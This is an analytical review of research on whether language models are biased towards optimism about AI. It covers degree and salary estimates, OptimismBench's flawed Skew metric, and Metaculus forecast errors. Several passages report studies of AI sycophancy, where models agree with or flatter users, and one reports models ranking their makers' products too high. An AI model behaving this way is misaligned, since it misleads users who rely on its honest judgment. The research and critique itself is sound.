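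Ordinary percentage errors don't work here, because 209 of the 608 programme-years had no awards, and nothing can be a percentage of zero. The researchers instead used

error = log((1 + predicted) / (1 + actual)).

If a model predicts 29 awards and the programme makes 19, the ratio is 30/20 = 1.5 and the error is +0.41. If it predicts 19 and the programme makes 29, the error is −0.41. The two errors cancel, as they should, whereas ordinary percentage errors of +53% and −34% would not.

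The headline figure compares these ratios between AI and other programmes. Suppose a matched computer science programme also made 19 awards and the model predicted 23, giving a ratio of 24/20 = 1.2. The relative overestimation of the AI programme is then 1.5/1.2 = 1.25, or 25%. It would also be 25% if the model predicted the AI programme's awards exactly and predicted only 15 for the other programme. The measure therefore shows that estimates for AI are higher relative to the actual numbers than estimates for other programmes, but not which estimates are wrong.

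Across all the models, the relative overestimation was 28.47% (95% confidence interval 12.8% to 46.3%). It was 38.94% when the researchers compared AI with computer science alone, so the result doesn't depend on including less fashionable subjects such as computer support. Most of the evidence comes from 2024, when the figure was 54.49%. The estimates for 2022 and 2023 were also positive, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

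The 209 programme-years with no awards may inflate these numbers. Predicting two awards for a programme that made none gives a ratio of 3, the same as predicting 59 for a programme that made 19. No model can predict fewer than zero awards, so any error on these programme-years is an overestimate. If AI programmes account for more than half of them, AI programmes will tend to look more overestimated than other programmes.

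A logarithmic scale also makes forecasts for unpredictable programmes look too high, even when the forecaster is right on average. Suppose a new programme is equally likely to make no awards or eight, and a forecaster predicts the correct average of four. With one added to each count, the ratio of predicted to actual awards is 5/1 in the first case and 5/9 in the second. Averaging the logarithms gives a typical ratio of 5/3, an apparent overestimate of 67%. The same forecast for a programme that always makes four awards would show no error. If AI programmes are less predictable than their neighbours, this effect may explain part of the 28.47%. Dividing total predicted awards by total actual awards, separately for each group, would avoid the problem.

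AI programmes are also newer. Before matching, 73% of AI programme-years had a record from the previous year, compared with 93% of the others. A new programme may award no degrees until its first students finish. The researchers matched programmes without a record to one another, but this could pair a new AI course with an established information technology course that had a gap in its reporting. The models received a previous-year count of zero for both, with a note that no record existed. When the researchers kept only the 462 programme-years with a record, the relative overestimation fell to 14.57%, with a confidence interval of 0.3% to 30.9% that barely excluded zero.

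That lower figure is the safer estimate of how much the models overrate AI programmes. Trabelsi and colleagues suggest that training text and preference training both contribute to this bias, but they didn't test either explanation.

### Differences between the models

If one underlying preference for AI explained all three results, the models that recommended AI most often should also have overestimated AI salaries and degrees most. The results in Trabelsi and colleagues show no such pattern:

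| Model | Lists that include AI | Extra overestimate of AI salaries (points) | Relative overestimation of AI degrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 86% | 5.8 | 22% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 85% | 7.4 | 12% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 82% | 4.6 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 81% | 5.9 | 10% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 81% | 5.6 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79% | 8.0 | 92% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 73% | 8.8 | 74% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 71% | 18.9 | 26% |
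| Llama-3.3-70B | 67% | 4.6 | 55% |
| Grok 4.3 | 65% | 8.1 | 9% |
| Granite-4.1-30B | 57% | 5.0 | 23% |

Grok 4.3 has the third-largest salary figure but the second-smallest degree figure, while Llama-3.3-70B is near the bottom for salaries and has the third-largest degree figure. Claude Sonnet 5 is close to average on salaries and has the largest overestimate of degrees. The rank correlation between salaries and degrees is about 0.2, where 1 means that two measures put the models in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. The correlation between the recommendations and each of the other two measures is slightly negative. Eleven models are too few to rule out a moderate link, especially as the degree estimates are noisy. The models may also share a preference of similar strength and differ for other reasons. Even so, someone who wanted a less biased model could not choose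 one from a single test.

### Whether models favour AI in general

Other researchers have tested whether models favour AI-written text, AI products or algorithms. Their results conflict and mostly concern the quality of what AI produces. A model could rate AI-written fiction poorly and still overestimate what an AI engineer earns, so these experiments are more relevant to whether models favour AI in general than to the estimates above.

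Models often prefer model-written text when it is unlabelled. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) gave models two descriptions of the same product, one by a person and one by a model, and asked which product to recommend. The models chose GPT-4's description 89% of the time, while human raters chose it 36% of the time. The gap was smaller for scientific abstracts (78% against 61%) and film summaries (70% against 58%), and it vanished for film summaries by the older GPT-3.5. There were only thirteen human raters, so the comparison is rough. The choices also had nothing to do with AI as a subject, and a model with this preference might equally favour a model-written warning about AI.

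Models also favour their makers' products. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank AI products for tasks such as coding and mathematics, then compared the rankings with the products' benchmark scores. On average, the models placed their own company's products 0.2 positions too high, equivalent to moving up one place in one ranking out of five. OpenAI's models showed the largest bias. Raising one company's product in a ranking lowers a competitor's, so this bias leaves the standing of AI as a whole unchanged.

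When researchers do reveal the author, the preference for AI text reverses. Haverals and Martin (2025), in *The human-authorship halo*, asked thirteen models to compare passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, which retells one trivial story in ninety-nine styles, with GPT-4's attempts at the same styles. The models judged which passage matched each style better. They chose GPT-4's version 49.4% of the time without labels, 29.8% with correct labels, and 64.1% with swapped labels. The labels moved the models' choices by 34.3 percentage points, compared with 13.7 points for 556 human participants. Describing the author as "an award-winning AI" made little difference.

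A similar but weaker effect appears when models judge arguments. *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a University of Zurich report on 192,000 assessments by four models, found that most of the models agreed slightly less with a text when told that another AI had written it.

Trust in algorithms is the closest of these topics to forecasting, and results have depended on how and when researchers asked. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (Bo, Mok and Anderson, 2026) tested eight models in 2024. The models first rated their trust in a human expert and an algorithm from 1 to 100 on 27 tasks, such as diagnosing a disease or predicting an election. Every model rated the human expert higher on average, by between 5 and 31 points. The models rated "an LLM agent" even lower than an "algorithm", the opposite of what a preference for their own kind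 would produce.

The researchers then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and ten by an algorithm, along with the outcomes, and asked them to bet $100 on one of the two. One had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%, and each was the more accurate one in half of the trials. Most of the models now tended to choose the algorithm. When the task was predicting students' performance, they chose it 69.9% of the time, often after seeing that the expert was far more accurate. When both predictors were algorithms, the models as a group showed no consistent preference, so the human label had caused the difference.

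Bo and colleagues repeated the work in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The average trust ratings for experts and algorithms were now close, but all six models rated the algorithm higher more often than chance would predict. In about eighteen months, the models' stated preference had moved from human experts towards algorithms. In the betting task, the newer models usually picked the better predictor, and their bias towards algorithms had shrunk and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.06). The experiments on unlabelled text used models as old as those in the first round, so their results may not hold for current models either.

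## Whether preference training tilts probabilities

Preference training could make a model optimistic about AI if raters like hopeful answers more than discouraging ones. Researchers have found that it can make models more likely to agree with users and to state high confidence, but a model can do both without leaning towards good outcomes. OptimismBench, a more direct test, labels 14 of 16 models optimistic and concludes that the training after pretraining sets the direction of a model's bias. However, its score only measures whether a model's estimates for success and failure add up to 100%, and optimism has no effect on that sum.

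### From raters' choices to a model's answers

Suppose a user asks whether an AI tool will pay for itself within a year, and raters compare two equally well-argued answers, one saying it probably will and the other saying it probably won't. Raters choose the encouraging answer 55% of the time. Developers then train a reward model to predict raters' choices by giving each answer a score. In the standard method, the encouraging answer's score minus the other's is the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer the encouraging answer, here ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20.

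Developers then adjust the chat model to produce answers with high scores, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive where this process ends if it runs to completion. In this simple case, their result says that the odds of an encouraging answer become

new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap),

where β is how strongly the training pushes for reward. If the model began by giving each answer half the time, a β of 1 makes it encouraging 55% of the time, just like the raters. A β of 10 makes it encouraging 88% of the time. A slight preference among raters can therefore become a strong habit in the model.

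The effect is small when the model already gives nearly the same answer every time. With a β of 10, an encouraging answer that started at 1% would rise only to 7%. Preference training could probably shift answers more on questions about the future of AI, because a model can argue plausibly for several answers.

The assumed 55% is the uncertain part of this account. Researchers have studied whether raters and reward models favor agreement and confidence, which is related to favoring good news but not the same.

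### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them when it shouldn't. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found it in five AI assistants. The assistants gave warmer feedback on an argument, poem or mathematical solution when users said they liked it, and harsher feedback when users said they disliked it.

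Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 of the comparisons that Anthropic had collected for training to see whether raters encourage this. Matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which answer a rater preferred, although no single feature changed the chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points. Raters also rewarded truthfulness. When the researchers selected answers more aggressively using the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

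Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the questions. When they chose the best-scored reply from a larger set, agreement with the user rose on those questions and fell on the others, as their theory predicts.

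More recent evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes warranted from unwarranted agreement with the user's claim. Overall, raters preferred the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public website Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with raters from five countries. The margin was often largest where agreement was warranted. For false claims about moral or personal matters, however, Chatbot Arena voters favoured the agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's raters slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

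Models that stand in for raters can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that were likely to make an automated judge favour sycophancy. They trained versions of a small Llama model with judges told either to emphasise these values or to play them down. Emphasising the values raised inappropriate agreement by about three percentage points compared with playing them down.

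Sycophancy can make a forecast about AI too hopeful or too gloomy, depending on the user's own view. A sycophantic model would tell an enthusiast that AI will transform her industry by 2028, and tell a worried user that it will destroy his job. If the question were neutral, it would have no view to agree with. Sycophancy would therefore produce optimism on average only if most users who reveal a view are hopeful about AI.

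Stored information about users could have the same effect even when the question reveals nothing about them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that, across 14 models, placing a matching user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven percentage points. They did not ask for forecasts, but the result suggests that an AI investor and an AI critic could get different probabilities from the same model.

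### Stated confidence

Reward models also give higher scores to confident answers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score to two copies of the same answer, 7–10 for one and 0–3 for the other. The reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the more confident copy, even when raters had rejected the answer. The researchers also compared two models before and after preference training. The models' stated confidence varied widely before training, but most scores were near the top of the scale afterwards.

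Higher confidence is sometimes justified. In the researchers' own results for Llama 3 8B when it answered directly, ordinary preference training reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on four of six sets of questions. Accuracy rose on all four, so some of the extra confidence was deserved.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six pairs of base and chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on multiple-choice questions. The chat models were more accurate, but in all six pairs their confidence matched their accuracy less well than the base models' did. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 6 percentage points for base models and 22 for chat models. Preference training may not be the only cause. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points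 out that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward confident guessing.

Overconfidence pushes probabilities towards 0% and 100%. An overconfident forecaster might say 85% when 70% was justified, and 15% when 30% was. If it correctly considers most AI milestones unlikely to arrive on time, overconfidence will make the probabilities it gives them too low.

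Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found a pattern closer to yes-bias. They asked models separately for their confidence in each of four possible answers, which should add up to 100% because only one answer is right. The Qwen3-4B chat model's average gap between confidence and accuracy was 65 percentage points, which is possible only if its four figures added up to more than 160% on average. The model overrated whichever answer it was asked about, and models could do the same with forecasts.

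### How OptimismBench works

Cho and Koshiyama wrote 60 short scenarios, ten each about study, business, everyday life, health habits, public policy and projects at work. In one, the owner of a neighbourhood clothing store considers selling online. She has basic computer skills but has never run an online shop, and a few regular customers have asked about ordering online. The researchers asked each model for the probability that the online shop becomes profitable and, separately, the probability that it does not. They told the models to act as outside observers and to ignore whether an outcome was desirable.

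None of the six subject areas is AI, and the scenarios leave out dates and named organisations. The benchmark could therefore detect general optimism, which might extend to AI, but not optimism specific to AI.

Each model answered every question 5–10 times. The researchers calculated its average Skew, which is P(success) − (100 − P(failure)), and called positive values optimistic and negative ones pessimistic. Fourteen of the 16 models had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two were Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 at −5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 at −7.7. Each model had a similar Skew in different languages, so the benchmark measures a stable property of the models.

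### The score does not measure optimism

Removing the brackets from the formula shows what that property is:

Skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100.

Success and failure play the same role in this sum, so swapping their probabilities leaves the score unchanged. A model scores zero whether it gives the shop a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure, or the reverse.

A small model of the errors makes the problem clearer. Let s be the probability of success that an unbiased forecaster would give, g the number of points that optimism adds to it, and y the number of points that yes-bias adds to whichever outcome the question names. Then

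P(success) = s + g + y

P(failure) = 100 − s − g + y.

Adding the two estimates and subtracting 100 gives a Skew of 2y. Optimism raises the first estimate and lowers the second by the same amount, so it cancels out. The score therefore measures a tendency to agree with the question, not optimism, although Cho and Koshiyama write that their design separates the two.

The paper's own examples show the difficulty. The abstract describes a model that gives a start-up a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Most readers would call this forecast hopeful, but its Skew is −15, which the benchmark classes as pessimistic. The appendix uses the same coding. It scores an answer from GPT-5.4, which gave a student a 72% chance of passing an exam and a 20% chance of failing, as 72 − (100 − 20) = −8, "a pessimistic response".

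*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) already uses this sum in a negation check, which requires the probabilities of an event and its opposite to add up to 1. OptimismBench averages the signed deviations from this rule.

Such deviations are common when a model answers related questions in separate chats. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, asked three models for probabilities of real future events and checked whether their answers broke basic rules of probability. In separate chats, the models broke the rules in more than half of the cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When the questions came in one chat, where a model could make its later answers fit its earlier ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro broke the rules in 10% of cases and Gemma 4 31B in only one of 30.

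A model's probabilities can be inconsistent even if it has no preference for good outcomes. Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, explain such inconsistency by assuming that a model combines its evidence about an event with a default expectation. Their default is 50%, which pulls the model's estimates for success and failure towards that value but leaves their sum at 100%. A default above 50% would raise the sum and one below 50% would lower it, whichever outcome was desirable.

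Skew is still a useful warning sign. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested seven leading models on a different rule of probability and found that persistent inconsistency on a question was a sign that the model's answer was wrong. But a large Skew doesn't show whether the model expects too much success or too little.

### Reworking the published figures

The difference between the two estimates, 2(s + g) − 100 in the symbols above, keeps the optimism without the yes-bias. Cho and Koshiyama report both averages for six of the models, from a smaller run with five answers per question, so readers can calculate it:

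| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 | +1.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 | −1.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 | −6.6 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 | +2.6 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 | −5.5 |

GPT-5.4-mini has the highest Skew of the six, but it rates success and failure as almost equally likely. The paper's discussion section gives slightly different averages, which reduce the difference to +0.3. Cho and Koshiyama recognise that the model inflates both estimates rather than simply favouring success, but they still list it as optimistic.

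Sonnet rates success as less likely than failure, which is some basis for calling it less hopeful than GPT-5.4-mini. But this gap is slightly larger for Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Pro 3.1, which the benchmark labels optimistic. Sonnet differs in giving low probabilities to both outcomes. The table has no figures for Opus 4.6, the other model the benchmark labels pessimistic, so we can't tell from its negative Skew how hopeful it is.

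The six models' forecasts also differ less than one would expect from their Skews. Averaging each model's stated chance of success with the chance implied by its answer about failure gives between 46% and 51% for all six. Cho and Koshiyama don't report margins of error for the separate averages, so the order of models with similar differences could easily be random.

The scenarios are invented and have no outcomes, so even the corrected difference can't show whether a model is too optimistic or too pessimistic. All six models would be too optimistic if 40% of such ventures succeeded in real life, and too pessimistic if 60% did. Cho and Koshiyama describe Sonnet's estimates of failure as nearly accurate because they average close to 50%, but there is no reason to treat 50% as the right answer. Comparisons between models are more reliable because the unknown success rate is the same for all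 of them and cancels out.

Several of the benchmark's conclusions remain true if "yes-bias" replaces "optimism". Fourteen of the 16 models give pairs of probabilities that add up to more than 100% on average, and the other two give pairs that add up to less. Smaller models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have higher sums than their larger ones, but Mistral's smaller model has a lower sum. These scores don't support the claim that most models favour good outcomes.

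### Base rates, warnings and recommendations

Cho and Koshiyama also gave models 15 questions that stated the relevant probability, such as the chance of admission to a course with a 25% acceptance rate. All the models repeated the stated figure, so their Skew was zero. Unlike the main scenarios, these questions have correct answers, so an answer of 35% to the admission question would have been optimistic. The models showed no optimism, but they only had to copy a number or do simple arithmetic.

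Forecasters usually have to judge how much a new case differs from past ones, which may make a base rate less helpful. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) tested models' probabilities for scientific hypotheses, half of which were supported. Telling models to start from 50% made their probabilities somewhat more accurate, but training them on a score that rewards accurate probabilities helped much more.

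In another test, the researchers warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and asked it to correct for this. Its average estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They describe this as removing about a third of its Skew of +10, but the average estimate and Skew are different quantities. An average of 49.5 across equal numbers of success and failure questions would mean a Skew of −1, so the 49.5 and the +10 can't describe the same set of answers.

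More importantly, a successful warning should lower the estimates for success and raise those for failure, so the overall average and the Skew could both stay the same. A fall in the average could mean the model lowered all its estimates, including those for failure. To find out whether the warning worked, the researchers would need to report results separately for questions about success and questions about failure.

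The same cancellation weakens their test for sycophancy. They described the person in the scenario as a stranger, as the model itself ("you") or as a close friend asking the model for advice, and the results changed by less than two points. But if the model had tried to encourage a friend by giving success a higher probability and failure a lower one, the Skew would not have changed. None of the versions was about the user or stated what the user believed, so the model also had no user to flatter or agree with.

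Finally, the researchers asked seven models how strongly they would recommend an action and, separately, its alternative, on a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 100 (strongly in favour). In the exam scenario, for example, the alternative was to keep to the current routine and not prioritise the exam. Six of the models had negative Skews, down to −69.6 for Llama 3.3-70B. The researchers conclude that models give optimistic estimates but cautious recommendations.

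A cautious adviser would score waiting higher than acting, but adding the two scores again cancels out this difference. Llama's scores added up to about 30, so its average answer was against both options. When the researchers asked how significant the opportunities and risks were, all seven models had positive Skews. This could simply reflect high ratings for both. Unlike probabilities, recommendations and ratings of importance don't have to add up to 100, so the opposite signs are not evidence of opposite attitudes.

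### Base models and chat models

Cho and Koshiyama's main evidence about training comes from 11 pairs of base and chat models. Adding 100 to each Skew gives the average sum of a model's two probabilities:

| Model | Base model's sum | Chat model's sum |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 114.6% | 109.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 87.6% | 78.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 100.4% | 84.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 116.1% | 102.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 116.1% | 99.9% |
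| Llama-3.2-1B | 66.3% | 107.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 93.6% | 118.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 101.9% | 121.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 96.9% | 112.2% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 82.5% | 136.0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 108.0% | 105.2% |

The sum fell in all five Qwen pairs and rose in all four Llama pairs. A pattern this regular is unlikely to be chance, and it shows that later training can change yes-bias a great deal. It doesn't show that Qwen's training makes models less hopeful or that Llama's makes them more so. Later training also didn't reliably make the models more consistent, since it brought the sum closer to 100% in five pairs and moved it further away in six.

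Some of the figures for the base models are also unreliable. Base models often fail to follow formatting instructions, and the researchers could use only 58–63% of the answers from the two largest Llama base models and 11% of those from Mistral's. If the unusable answers differed from the others, the comparison would be inaccurate.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that confidence matched accuracy less well in chat models than in their base models for both Qwen and Llama, so the split between the two families does not appear in their results. Confidence in factual answers and yes-bias in forecasts therefore seem to respond differently to training. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that the chat version of Llama 2 was more sensitive to a question's wording than the base version, which fits the larger deviations from 100% in most of the Llama pairs.

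Cho and Koshiyama suggest that the split may come from what each developer rewards. They describe Qwen's training as favoring truthfulness more and Llama's as favoring helpfulness more, but they didn't test this explanation. Their model pairs also couldn't isolate the effect of preference training, because chat models learn from example conversations too, and often from tasks with checkable answers.

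Existing models would allow a better test. Leng and colleagues compared two pairs of models. Both models in each pair had learned from example conversations, and they differed only in that one had then gone through preference training. Researchers could ask each model for the probability that an AI project succeeds and the probability that it fails, then subtract the probability of failure from that of success. If preference training creates optimism about AI, this difference should rise after training, and by more than it does for similar projects without AI. Cho and Koshiyama have released all their models' answers, so anyone could already do the same subtraction for their 11 pairs, but only for scenarios about exams, shops and exercise routines.

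## Errors on 568 questions whose answers are known

Spiro tested three models on questions that have resolved, so their forecasts can be checked against what happened, unlike forecasts for OptimismBench's invented scenarios. All three models put too much probability on "yes", most of all on questions about technology. The technology result could mean that the models are optimistic about the pace of progress, but very few of the questions were about technology, and tests of other models have found biases in both directions. Spiro also found that the three models' errors were closely correlated, which is weaker evidence of a shared bias than it appears.

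### Three models and a human crowd

The 568 yes-or-no questions came from Metaculus. Each had at least 20 human forecasters and resolved between January 2019 and December 2025. In 2025, Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a probability on each question, without letting them search or write out their reasoning.

| | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Human crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
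| Brier score, all 568 questions | 0.183 | 0.161 | 0.182 | 0.084 |
| Brier score, 414 questions without likely leaks | 0.242 | 0.212 | 0.248 | 0.100 |
| Average signed error | +0.118 | +0.071 | +0.140 | not given |
| Average calibration gap | 0.115 | 0.079 | 0.149 | not given |

The crowd was far more accurate than the models. But people could read the news while a question was open, and the models had only their training text.

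The models also had an advantage, because many of the questions had resolved before the models' training ended. Spiro treated a question as likely leaked if all three models gave the correct outcome a probability above 95%, and found 154 of these. Removing them brings the scores of GPT-4o and Gemini close to 0.25, the score for answering 50% every time. But this rule removes only questions that the models got right, so it makes them look worse than they are. The crowd's score also worsens on the remaining questions, which suggests that some of the 154 were easy rather than leaked.

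All three models are now old. In July 2026 ForecastBench, which regularly compares AI and human forecasters, reported that the best models had probably matched superforecasters, the people with the strongest records. Spiro's Brier scores are therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of current models, and the size of the lean may have changed too.

### What the signed errors show

A signed error of +0.118 means GPT-4o's probabilities were 11.8 percentage points too high on average. Its forecasts therefore implied about 67 more "yes" outcomes than occurred (568 × 0.118).

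Almost all of the three models' miscalibration was in the direction of "yes". Spiro sorted each model's forecasts into ten bins and averaged the absolute gaps between forecast and observed frequency. If a model had been too high in some bins and too low in others, its signed errors would have partly cancelled, and the average gap would be much larger than the average signed error. The two figures are nearly equal for all three models.

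Spiro points out that leaked answers probably hide part of the lean, because a model that remembers an outcome makes little error. If the errors on the 154 likely leaks were close to zero, the average error on the other 414 questions would be about +0.16 for GPT-4o, +0.10 for Claude and +0.19 for Gemini. *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models* (2026) found a similar pattern in newer models' forecasts about territorial and diplomatic events. Three models that could not have seen the outcomes gave forecasts that averaged 2.0 percentage points above market prices, while forecasts from a model whose training data extended past the outcomes averaged only 0.35 points above.

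Ignorance could also produce this lean, even without a preference for "yes". Spiro doesn't report how many of the questions resolved "yes", but if the share was near the usual 30% on Metaculus, a model that forecast halfway between 50% and the true probabilities would have an average signed error of +0.10, about the same as these three. Spiro would have had to ask each question in reverse as well to tell partial ignorance from a preference for "yes".

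The errors also don't show whether the models' forecasts were biased toward good outcomes. Forecasts with that bias would give probabilities that were too high for product launches and too low for wars, but Spiro sorted the questions by topic, not by whether "yes" was good or bad.

### Technology questions

The breakdown by topic uses fewer questions and splits them at November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The figure for models is the average across the three models.

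| Topic | Models' signed error | Human crowd's, before ChatGPT | Human crowd's, after ChatGPT | Questions resolved before | Questions resolved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | +0.249 | +0.250 | −0.081 | 16 | 8 |
| Society | +0.167 | +0.133 | +0.027 | 31 | 15 |
| Health | +0.121 | −0.016 | +0.168 | 34 | 6 |
| Economics | +0.079 | +0.001 | +0.017 | 20 | 11 |
| Geopolitics | +0.074 | +0.068 | −0.065 | 90 | 19 |

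The lean towards "yes" is largest on technology questions, as we would expect if AI forecasters were optimistic about AI. Most of these questions ask whether something will arrive by a deadline, so leaning towards "yes" usually means expecting it too soon. Human forecasters made almost exactly the same error before ChatGPT. Their probabilities on the 16 technology questions implied four more arrivals than occurred.

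The 24 technology questions are too few to establish that the models lean more on technology than on other topics. Signed errors on single questions typically have a standard deviation of about 0.4, so an average over 24 questions has a standard error of about 0.08. The models' lean on the other four topics averages +0.10, which leaves an excess of 0.15 for technology, less than two standard errors. Technology also has the highest average of the five topics, and the highest of five noisy averages tends to be an overestimate. The evidence for the human crowd's apparent reversal after ChatGPT is weaker still, because it comes from only eight questions, and a single different outcome would move their average by 0.125, more than enough to change its sign.

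The result is weak evidence that these models expected technology to arrive too soon, but it isn't direct evidence about AI, because Spiro doesn't say how many of the technology questions were about AI.

### Other tests of yes-bias

Another early test found a lean towards "yes". In late 2023, Schoenegger and colleagues asked twelve models about 31 Metaculus questions within two days of each question opening, so no model could have seen the answers. The average forecast was 57%, but 45% of the events happened. Ignorance can't easily explain this, since it would pull forecasts towards 50%, not past it. However, the 1,007 forecasts covered only 31 outcomes, and the 12-point gap is about one and a half standard errors.

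Pratt, Blumberg and colleagues (2024) reported the opposite in *Can Language Models Use Forecasting Strategies?*. They tested Google's PaLM 2 on 78 events from a prediction market for Google employees. With the simplest prompt, the model's forecasts averaged 25%, compared with 33% for the market. When they reversed each question to ask for the probability that the event would not happen, the model's forecasts averaged 60%. The two averages add up to less than 100%, so the model underrated whichever outcome the question named.

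Averaging the two answers removes this effect. PaLM 2 gave the events an average chance of 25% when asked directly and 40% when asked the reversed questions. The average of the two is 32.5%, almost the same as the market's estimate. The separate Brier scores for events that did and did not happen imply that about a quarter of the events happened. PaLM 2's answers to the direct questions were therefore about right on average, but only because two errors cancelled out. It expected too many events to happen, as the employees did, and it was biased against whatever outcome the question named.

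PaLM 2 gave higher probabilities when Pratt and colleagues told it to give its reasons first. Spiro told the models not to explain their answers, so forecasters that reason at length may not show the same leans.

Results for newer models are just as mixed:

- *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) asked current models whether late-stage cancer trials would be completed. The average forecasts ranged from 66% for Claude to 71% for GPT-5.5, and 75% of the trials were completed. Completion was both the "yes" answer and the good outcome, so these models showed neither yes-bias nor optimism.
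- Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six models whether particular scientific advances would happen by a given date. GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 favoured "yes", most of the others favoured "no", and DeepSeek R1 was roughly balanced.

In the cancer trials, most of the events happened and the forecasts were too low, which suggests that some of the lean comes from uncertainty. Questions about AI milestones, like most on Metaculus, usually resolve "no", so uncertain models will tend to look optimistic about the pace of AI progress.

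Wu and colleagues also show that favouring "yes" is different from expecting advances early. They asked the models to date advances, and GPT-5.4's typical answer was 6.5 months too late. The test exaggerates lateness because it includes only advances that had appeared by March 2026. GPT-5.4's training data ended in August 2025, so its date for a new advance could be years too late but only a few months too early. Even so, a model's answers to yes-or-no questions are a poor guide to the dates it would give.

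Adding news can also push a forecast towards "yes". In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, Karkar and Chopra (2026) gave four models up to ten news excerpts per question. With the news, three models each got two to four fewer of the 25 technology questions right, and GPT-5 got the same number right. In an example from another topic, a model correctly doubted that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June, then changed its answer after reading headlines that called such a rise likely. News about AI is full of announced plans, so a forecaster with search could make the same mistake about AI. But Karkar and Chopra don't report whether the models' errors leaned towards "yes" overall, and in another example the news led a model to change a correct "yes" to a "no".

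### Why a correlation of 0.77 shows little

Spiro's main result is that the models' signed errors were highly correlated. The correlation was 0.82 between GPT-4o and Claude and about 0.75 for each of the other two pairs, which gives an average of 0.77 across all three. Spiro concludes that the three models act as "a single oracle with noise".

Some of this correlation arises because each error is a forecast minus an outcome, and the outcome is the same for every model. When an event happens that every model assigned a low probability, all their errors are strongly negative, even if the forecasts were made independently.

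Random guesses show how large this effect can be. Suppose two computers each pick a random number between 0 and 1 as their forecast, and half of the events happen. The forecasts have nothing in common, so the only thing that the two errors share is the outcome y. Their correlation is

r = Var(y) / (Var(y) + Var(p)),

where Var(y) is the variance of the outcomes, here 1/4, and Var(p) is the variance of each computer's forecasts, here 1/12. That gives r = 0.75. Two sources of pure noise would have errors almost as correlated as those of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini.

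Spiro compares the 0.77 with correlations of 0.1–0.3 between people in earlier research. But people forecasting the same yes-or-no events are also judged against the same outcomes, so their errors should be highly correlated too. The comparison is fair only if the lower figures come from the same kind of question, which Spiro doesn't show.

Spiro could better look for shared errors by correlating the models' forecasts separately for events that happened and events that didn't. The outcome is the same within each group, so any remaining correlation must come from the forecasts.

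*Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem by measuring how far apart the models' probabilities were, without using the outcomes. On 113 Metaculus questions from 2025, GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar forecasts, while Grok 4 and a model trained specifically for forecasting differed more. Models often agree, but that isn't necessarily a sign of error, because two excellent forecasters with the same information should give similar answers.

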